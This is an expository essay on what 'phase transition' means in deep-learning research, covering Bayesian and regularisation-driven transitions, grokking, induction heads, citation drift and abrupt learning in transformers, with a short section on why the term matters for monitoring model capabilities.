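Suppose, for example, that two quantities both rise along an s-shaped curve and reach their halfway point at time *N*². The rise from 10% to 90% takes 0.44*N*² for quantity A and 4.4*N* for quantity B.

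| *N* | Halfway time for both | Duration of A's rise | Duration of B's rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 44 | 44 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 4,400 | 440 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 440,000 | 4,400 |

At *N* = 10, the curves for A and B are identical. At *N* = 1,000, A's rise still lasts 44% of the halfway time, but B's lasts only 0.44%. On a time axis rescaled by *N*², A's curve keeps the same smooth shape for every *N*, while B's approaches a jump. A and B can't be told apart by their tight time scale, which is the same for both, or by a single curve at *N* = 10.

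### How a transition softens at finite size

In Lavie and colleagues' theory, the action is approximately a large number Λ times a landscape that doesn't depend on Λ. Here Λ = *χL*, where *χ* is a scale factor that increases as the noise in the model decreases. In the main experiments, *χ* is 30 and *L* is 25, so Λ is 750.

Suppose that the uniform and copying valleys are equally wide. If the copying valley is deeper by *d*, it holds a share of the posterior equal to 1/(1 + e^(−Λ*d*)):

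| Depth advantage of copying, *d* | Share when Λ = 75 | Share when Λ = 750 | Share when Λ = 7,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.004 | 43% | 5% | Almost 0% |
| −0.001 | 48% | 32% | 0.06% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.001 | 52% | 68% | 99.94% |
| 0.004 | 57% | 95% | Almost 100% |

More training data gradually makes copying the deeper valley, so *d* rises smoothly through zero. At any finite Λ, the share of copying and the average value of *c* also change smoothly. The share rises from 10% to 90% over a range of *d* about 4.4/Λ wide, so a Λ ten times larger makes the range ten times narrower. Similarly, according to *Finite-Size Effects and Critical Behavior of the Deconfinement Phase Transition*, the temperature range of a rounded first-order transition in a physical system shrinks in inverse proportion to the volume, while the peak in the specific heat grows in proportion to the volume.

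In the linear version, the change from uniform attention to copying would not keep narrowing in this way, because its slope has a finite limit. Increasing Λ would reduce the random scatter around the curve but would not create a corner.

The distribution of the order parameter can also help distinguish a first-order transition from a smooth crossover. In *Semiclassical and Continuum Limits of Four-Dimensional CDT* (2023), a work on quantum gravity, the distribution near a first-order transition typically has two peaks, one for each phase. In the copying task, this would mean that some sampled networks copy weakly and others strongly, with few in between. A smooth crossover would normally produce a single peak that moves.

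These tests can fail if the systems are too small. *Finite-size scaling theory of Rényi thermal entropy* (2025) warns that a weakly first-order transition may look continuous at small sizes, so the absence of first-order signs is inconclusive. *Global Structure of Conformal Theories in the SU(3) Gauge Theory* (2013) runs all its physics simulations on a grid of fixed size and accepts that the transition it proposes could turn out to be a crossover.

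Lavie and colleagues avoid extrapolating from small systems by taking the limit in their equations. Their experiments are better evidence for where the jump occurs than for how sharp it is. The dataset sizes they list near the softmax jump are 250, 275, 300 and 400, so a smooth change over a few dozen sequences could look like a jump. They also varied *L*, which is part of Λ, but used those runs to check where the boundary lies, not whether the jump narrows.

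The limit also differs somewhat from making a piece of iron larger. Raising *L* enlarges the system, but raising *χ* reduces the noise, which is more like cooling the iron towards absolute zero. Both concentrate the posterior in the deepest valley, so either can make a smooth change sharp.

### What the result leaves out

The theory covers one head in one layer, with a label supplied at every position. A language model has many heads and layers, and it learns to copy only because copying helps it predict the next token. Natural text also has structure that random tokens lack. The derivation also assumes that the model's internal dimension is infinite and that regularisation is strong. Lavie and colleagues say the natural next step is to study a two-layer transformer that can't see later tokens, partly because a second layer might change the type of transition.

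As with the other Bayesian results, the horizontal axis is dataset size, so the theory doesn't predict how fast a network will change during training. Lavie and colleagues describe their result as an account of abrupt emergence "reminiscent of" what researchers observe in large language models. That comparison is fair, but finding a first-order transition in this theory doesn't show that the induction bump is a phase transition.

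*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) derives a threshold in the amount of data for another attention model, between attention based on the positions of tokens and attention based on their meaning. The network uses the simpler positional method when data is scarce, and its error drops noticeably once it has enough data to learn the semantic one. Together with Catteau and colleagues' result, this makes it less likely that such transitions are peculiar to the copying task, although all three models are highly simplified.

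### Regularisation strength as the control parameter

An experimenter can also keep the data fixed and vary the strength of regularisation, as Ziyin and Ueda (2022) did for deep linear networks with weight decay in *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*. Their order parameter measures the size of the weights in the last layer. They call a transition first-order if the slope of the lowest achievable loss against weight decay strength *γ* jumps, and second-order if the slope is continuous but its rate of change jumps.

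They proved that the number of hidden layers determines the type of transition:

| Hidden layers | Transition | Approximate *γ* in their example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | – |
| 1 | Second-order | 0.45 |
| 2 | First-order | 0.15 |

Any larger finite number of hidden layers also gives a first-order transition.

The product models from earlier show why. Suppose two numbers *x* and *y* should have a product of 1, and the loss is (1 − *xy*)² + *γ*(*x*² + *y*²). As *γ* increases, the best product falls continuously as 1 − *γ* until it reaches zero at *γ* = 1, where its slope changes abruptly and it stays at zero. With three numbers and the same kind of penalty, the best product falls to 0.5 at *γ* ≈ 0.40 and then jumps to zero. When the three numbers are small enough, their product reduces the error by less than the penalty adds, so zero remains a local minimum however weak the penalty is.

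These transitions are sharp even in a model with two or three weights. Ziyin and Ueda stress that their theory applies to networks of every size, not only infinitely large ones. As in the toy model of superposition, a finite model can have a sharp transition because the calculation keeps only the best weights. Ziyin and Ueda also proved that the lowest achievable loss can't itself jump in a network of finite depth. If the final loss of trained networks does jump, it may be because some runs got stuck in a local minimum.

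Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, applied the same idea to a network that recognises handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 128 neurons each. They increased the regularisation strength in small steps, each time training the network to convergence from the previous step's weights. The error rose in five pronounced jumps, and at each jump the network lost the ability to recognise particular digits. Three networks with different starting weights followed indistinguishable curves, and a learning rate ten times higher gave the same transitions.

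These jumps are more informative about what the network has learned than the single transition in Ziyin and Ueda's model, where the network loses everything it has learned. Ersoy and colleagues explain the jumps by the shape of the error landscape. Where this landscape curves downwards, adding the penalty can create two minima, and the network eventually moves to the one with smaller weights. They tested this near one of the five jumps and found directions of negative curvature just before it, as their explanation requires.

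Ersoy and colleagues' procedure doesn't show exactly where the two minima become equally deep, because a network can remain in the higher one for a while. They note that the observed jump typically comes at a stronger penalty than the calculated crossing point. They also report smaller transitions visible on closer inspection. Telling whether each of these is a jump or a steep but smooth change would take finer steps in the penalty and networks of several sizes. They acknowledge that it is still an open question how the sequence of networks at different penalties relates to the path of an ordinary training run.

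## How papers use and cite the term, and what they could say instead

Lavie and colleagues say which quantity jumps and what condition makes it jump. Many authors say neither. A related-work section may then give the result only one sentence, so readers may learn only that it was called a "phase transition".

### Three citations compared with their sources

*The Geometry of Thought* (Anderson, 2026) studies how language models of two sizes represent their reasoning. Its literature review applies the term "phase transition" to the results of Olsson and colleagues on induction heads, Power and colleagues on grokking, and Wei and colleagues on emergent abilities.

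| Result | Description in the citing paper | Description closer to the original evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | "phase transitions in loss curves"; elsewhere, "a discrete shift in model capabilities" | In-context learning improved abruptly as induction heads formed, and in small models it depended on those heads |
| Grokking | "a phase transition in representation structure" | Accuracy on unseen examples rose long after the network had fitted its training examples |
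| Emergent abilities | "phase transitions in capability space" | Scores on some tasks rose sharply from smaller models to larger ones |

The mismatch is largest for grokking. Power and colleagues don't use the term "phase transition" in their main text, and they tracked only accuracy and loss during training. Even the loss curve lacks the usual s-shape, because in their main example the loss on unseen examples rose from about step 100 to step 100,000 before falling.

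They looked at structure only in networks that had already generalised. They plotted the output weights in two dimensions, placing similar symbols close together, and some of the plots reflected the mathematics of the task. For modular addition, repeatedly adding 8 traced a path around a circle. These plots can't show when the circle formed, or whether it formed suddenly, because they were made after the network had generalised. Nanda and colleagues later tracked such a circuit through training and found that it grew gradually.

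Both of Anderson's sentences about induction heads link them to the transition, but neither mentions the ablations or the smeared-key experiment, which are the best evidence for a claim about mechanism. "Discrete" is also too strong for a change that took more than a billion tokens of training.

The description of emergent abilities is the most careful of the three because Anderson adds that later work disputes whether the transitions depend on the metric.

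### How a claim changes as papers pass it on

Suppose one paper reports that accuracy rose suddenly, and a second paper calls this a phase transition, meaning only the steep curve. A researcher who studies representations takes the term to mean a change in representations and cites the result as a precedent in a third paper. Everyone has used the term correctly by their own definition, but the third paper now contains a claim that the first paper's experiments didn't test.

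Grokking is especially prone to this because later researchers did find structure in such networks. Readers can easily credit the original paper with that discovery and assume that the structure formed as suddenly as the accuracy rose. This is a plausible explanation for Anderson's wording, though the actual reason is unknown.

A citation can also make a change look more gradual than it was. Barez and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues for the idea that many heads develop induction-like behaviour gradually and that only their combined effect is sharp. But Singh and colleagues also found the sharp change in networks with a single active second-layer head, so it can't come only from adding up many heads.

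Inaccurate precedents make a new claim look more ordinary than it is. Anderson reports that scale triggers a phase transition in legal reasoning. Part of the evidence is the number of dimensions needed to capture 95% of the variation in a model's internal states as it reasons. For legal reasoning, that number was 501 in a model with 8 billion weights and 274 in one with 70 billion. For mathematics, it was 501 in both.

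Measurements at two model sizes can't show that a change is abrupt, because a steady fall and a sudden drop would both fit them. If the number of dimensions fell steadily with the logarithm of model size, a model with about 24 billion weights would need roughly 390. If the number dropped suddenly, that model would probably need close to 501, like the smaller model, or 274, like the larger one. The models also come from different releases, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so size may not be the only cause of the difference. "Legal reasoning used fewer dimensions in the larger model" would describe the finding without implying anything about the sizes in between.

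### Broad definitions

Some papers use the term for almost any difference between early and late training. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier reports of phase transitions into four groups: changes in gradients, the curvature of the loss, the path of the weights, and behaviour or ability.

Their own experiments measure how sensitive training is to a tiny change in the weights. They trained two identical copies of an image classifier on the same data in the same order, but slightly changed one copy's weights at a chosen step. In one network, a change before about step 2,500 led the copies to solutions separated by a barrier of higher loss, and the copies often disagreed about test images. Later changes had much less effect.

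This difference between two periods of training fits none of the four readings well, because sensitivity can fall without a plateau in the loss or a new circuit. Using one name for all these changes also suggests that they are one event, which would require them to happen at about the same time in the same run. Zhou and colleagues check this for one other quantity, a matrix that describes how training on one image affects the output for another. The matrix stabilized at about the time the sensitivity fell, which is some evidence for a shared boundary, but only for the quantities they measured.

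Barez and colleagues also use the term broadly, but they define it. In their survey, the term covers qualitative shifts in things such as behaviour and representations, and they state that these shifts need not be simultaneous or discontinuous. This broad definition is reasonable because a survey has to discuss papers that use the term in many ways, and it prevents the confusion between accuracy and structure within the survey.

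The definition gives no test for when a shift counts as qualitative, so it is hard to say what would not be a phase transition. The definition is also lost when a later author cites the survey with a sentence such as "Barez and colleagues describe phase transitions in syntax learning."

### Asking for an order parameter

Zhao (2026) sets a stricter condition in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory. Zhao uses the term in a practical sense, because grokking experiments usually have no infinite-size limit built in, but says that anyone who proposes a phase transition should name an order parameter that is low in one regime and high in the other. An example is how closely a network's weights match the frequencies used in modular addition. The order parameter should be tied to the mechanism, and it is most convincing when it differs from the metric it is meant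 to explain. Otherwise, a jump in accuracy would be both the evidence for the transition and what the transition is meant to explain.

Applying this condition would have exposed the problem with the grokking citation, since Power and colleagues tracked no measure of representation. But it is weaker than the physicist's condition, because Zhao's order parameter may rise gradually. The measures of the modular addition circuit do rise gradually. They connect the jump in accuracy to a mechanism, but they are also evidence against the circuit itself having appeared abruptly. Zhao also recommends testing whether the change gets sharper as the experimenter varies the network's width or the amount of data, which would help separate these cases.

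Finding a suitable order parameter for a new result can also be difficult. Researchers were able to measure alignment with the right frequencies because the mathematics of modular addition was already known, but for most language model abilities, nobody knows what the finished mechanism looks like.

For claims about abilities that emerge with scale, Zhao asks authors to specify the series of models, the distribution of questions and the scoring rule. The mix of questions alone can create an apparent threshold. In this invented example, half the questions are easy and half are hard:

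| Model | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Second | 50% | 20% | 35% |
| Third | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Fourth | 50% | 40% | 45% |
| Largest | 60% | 50% | 55% |

The overall score is flat for three sizes and then rises, although performance on the hard questions improves by ten points with each increase in size. Zhao uses "mechanistic emergence" only when a qualitatively different internal mechanism explains the ability, and wants evidence from interventions such as ablation.

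### Using it as an analogy, then looking inside

Gopalani, Lubana and Hu (2024), in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, use the term only as a comparison. They trained a small BERT model to fill in missing numbers in 7 × 7 tables, with new tables at every step. Each table was a rank-two matrix, so the visible numbers helped determine the missing ones. The loss dropped suddenly at about step 15,000 of 50,000. They call the drop "reminiscent of" phase transitions in physical systems, and give this resemblance as their reason for comparing the model at step 4,000 with the finished one.

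At step 4,000, the model copied the visible numbers and output roughly zero for the missing ones. When the experimenters replaced the missing-number marker with 0.44, the model copied that value too. Its mean squared error on missing entries was 0.224, close to the 0.222 expected from always outputting zero. Forcing every head to spread its attention equally did not change this error. In the finished model, the same intervention raised the error from 0.013 to 0.218, nearly back to the plateau. By then, some heads attended to the missing number's row and others to its column.

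Comparing two checkpoints so far apart can't show when the change happened, but a further test showed that the model was still copying at step 14,000. Some parts of the model changed at other times. The representations of the numbers were close to their final arrangement before the drop, while positions in the same column weren't clearly grouped until step 20,000 or later.

Gopalani and colleagues also gave the early model the finished model's attention weights, but its error on missing entries stayed at about 0.22. Other parts of the early model probably couldn't yet use what they supplied. To see which parts caused the delay, the researchers reset one type of component at a time and retrained it with everything else fixed at its final values. Retraining the MLP layers or number representations produced no plateau, but retraining the attention layers or position representations did. The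 position representations took until almost step 40,000, far longer than the whole model had needed.

This is good evidence for a change of mechanism, although Gopalani and colleagues don't know exactly how the trained model calculates the missing numbers. They also call the change an "algorithmic shift" from copying to completion. That is a better name than "phase transition" because it describes what changed and doesn't imply a test they never ran.

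### Why the distinction matters for warnings

According to Barez and colleagues, phase transitions matter for AI safety because they make it harder to forecast what a model will be able to do. If a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training, testing an earlier checkpoint gives limited assurance about the finished model. Whether it would help to monitor the model's internals depends on what causes the sudden improvement:

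| Cause of the sudden improvement | What might give a warning |
|---|---|
| All-or-nothing scoring of a skill that improves smoothly | A continuous score, with no need to look inside the model |
| A mechanism that forms slowly before behaviour changes | A progress measure, as in modular addition |
| A mechanism that forms quickly, shortly before behaviour changes | A measure of the structure, but with little notice, as with BERT's syntactic attention |
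| A first-order transition between two solutions | Perhaps a test of whether the second solution is already stable, since the order parameter itself may give no sign |

Someone who knows only that a "phase transition" occurred can't tell which row applies. Barez and colleagues caution that even in the favourable cases, nearly all the evidence relies on hindsight, and that nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a particular transition before it happened.

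Some forecasts avoid the problem by not using model internals. Snell and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues review, fine-tuned small models on a task, which makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depended on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would emerge in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

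A monitoring plan also needs a number to watch, an acceptable range, and a response if the number leaves that range. Barez and colleagues outline such a plan and report that nobody has published a complete version at scale. The rule "pause if there is a phase transition" would be useless in such a plan, because two engineers could look at the same run and disagree about whether to pause. A measured component may also change roles. For example, some induction heads later become function vector heads, so a monitor that tracks only their original behaviour could miss what they do next.

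### What developmental interpretability needs

Developmental interpretability depends on the term more directly. Its proponents say it is worth pursuing if many of a network's important structures form in phase transitions, which they treat as an open question.

If "phase transition" means a steep stretch in some curve, the assumption is probably true but not very helpful, because such stretches may be everywhere. If it means a Bayesian transition, the direct evidence still comes from small, simplified models. The programme may need only an intermediate claim, that structures form in a recognisable order during periods that researchers can identify with some measurement.

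One of its results suggests that abruptness may not be essential. Barez and colleagues describe work by Wang and colleagues (2025), who estimated the LLC separately for each attention head of a two-layer model. The curves for different types of head moved apart progressively during training. Wang and colleagues also found a previously unknown circuit for common sequences of tokens that can have other tokens between them. Their method has an advantage over the usual test for induction heads because it doesn't require specifying the types of head in advance. But the calculations take a lot of compute, and so far researchers have applied the method only to toy models.

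The size of transitions may be a more serious problem than their sharpness. A co-author of the 2023 toy-model paper expected transitions to range from large ones that affect the whole network to small ones, such as a single feature entering superposition. The large ones should be easiest to find. The co-author accepted that the programme could fail if all the transitions that matter for safety are too small to study without a great deal of compute or much more sophisticated methods. Showing that a few large changes are abrupt would not rule out that possibility.

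### Objections to being more precise

The loose term has been useful. It encouraged Gopalani and colleagues to look inside their model, and it led physicists to apply their own methods to grokking. A strict rule against it might have discouraged some of this work. But a paper can use an analogy to motivate an experiment and still describe the result in more specific terms. Gopalani and colleagues did this with almost no extra effort, making the comparison in one sentence and then reporting what they found.

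Another objection is that the strict sense hardly applies to neural networks, because every real network is finite and a training run is not a series of equilibrium states. If the term were limited to that sense, almost nobody who studies training could use it. This is largely right about training, but less so about trained networks. Rubin and colleagues showed a change that became sharper as networks grew, and the best weights of a small model can jump at an exact threshold. A strict claim is therefore possible with the right experiment.

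The October 2023 commenter asked authors to say which sense of "phase transition" they mean, but didn't ask them to give up the loose one. Authors who don't need the physics can write "sudden drop", "stage" or "breakthrough" instead, and those who prefer to keep "phase transition" can specify the sense in one extra clause.

Anderson's citations suggest that even specialists can't always tell from context what the term means. The same paper on induction heads appears once as evidence about loss curves and once as evidence about capabilities, and a reader who hasn't opened it can't tell which description is more accurate.

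### One result, written up four ways

Suppose that a researcher trains a language model on computer code, where each closing bracket must match one of three types of opening bracket. From step 1,000 to step 8,000, the loss on closing brackets stays near 1.1, which is what an even guess among the three types would give. By step 9,000 it has fallen to 0.1, which corresponds to a probability of about 90% for the right bracket. The researcher could describe this in any of four ways:

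1. *"The loss on closing brackets fell from 1.1 to 0.1 between steps 8,000 and 9,000."* This needs checkpoints every 100 steps or so, a stated time axis and several random seeds. The measure is already continuous, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the fall.

2. *"During these steps, an attention head began to find the matching opening bracket, and the model came to rely on it."* The researcher would have to measure the head's attention at each checkpoint and show that ablating it hurts the model after the fall but not before. Swapping in the head's output from a text with a different opening bracket should also change the model's answer. To claim that the head's formation caused the fall, the researcher would have to interfere with the head during training and see whether the fall moved or disappeared.

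3. *"Training left a saddle point at which the model guesses evenly among the three types, and moved to another critical point."* A plateau in the bracket loss isn't enough, because the model is still learning other things and its total gradient may be far from zero. The researcher could train a network on brackets alone, then check that the gradient almost vanishes on the plateau, that the loss curves downwards in some direction there, and that the weights end up near a second critical point.

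4. *"Above a critical amount of training data, attention to the matching bracket jumps."* The original run has no bearing on this, since its dataset stayed the same throughout. The researcher would have to train new networks to convergence on many dataset sizes and measure the head's attention in each. Repeating this with larger networks would show whether the rise narrows towards a jump or keeps the same width. For a Bayesian transition, the researcher would sample weights from the posterior at each dataset size and check whether most of the probability moves from networks without the matching head to networks with it.
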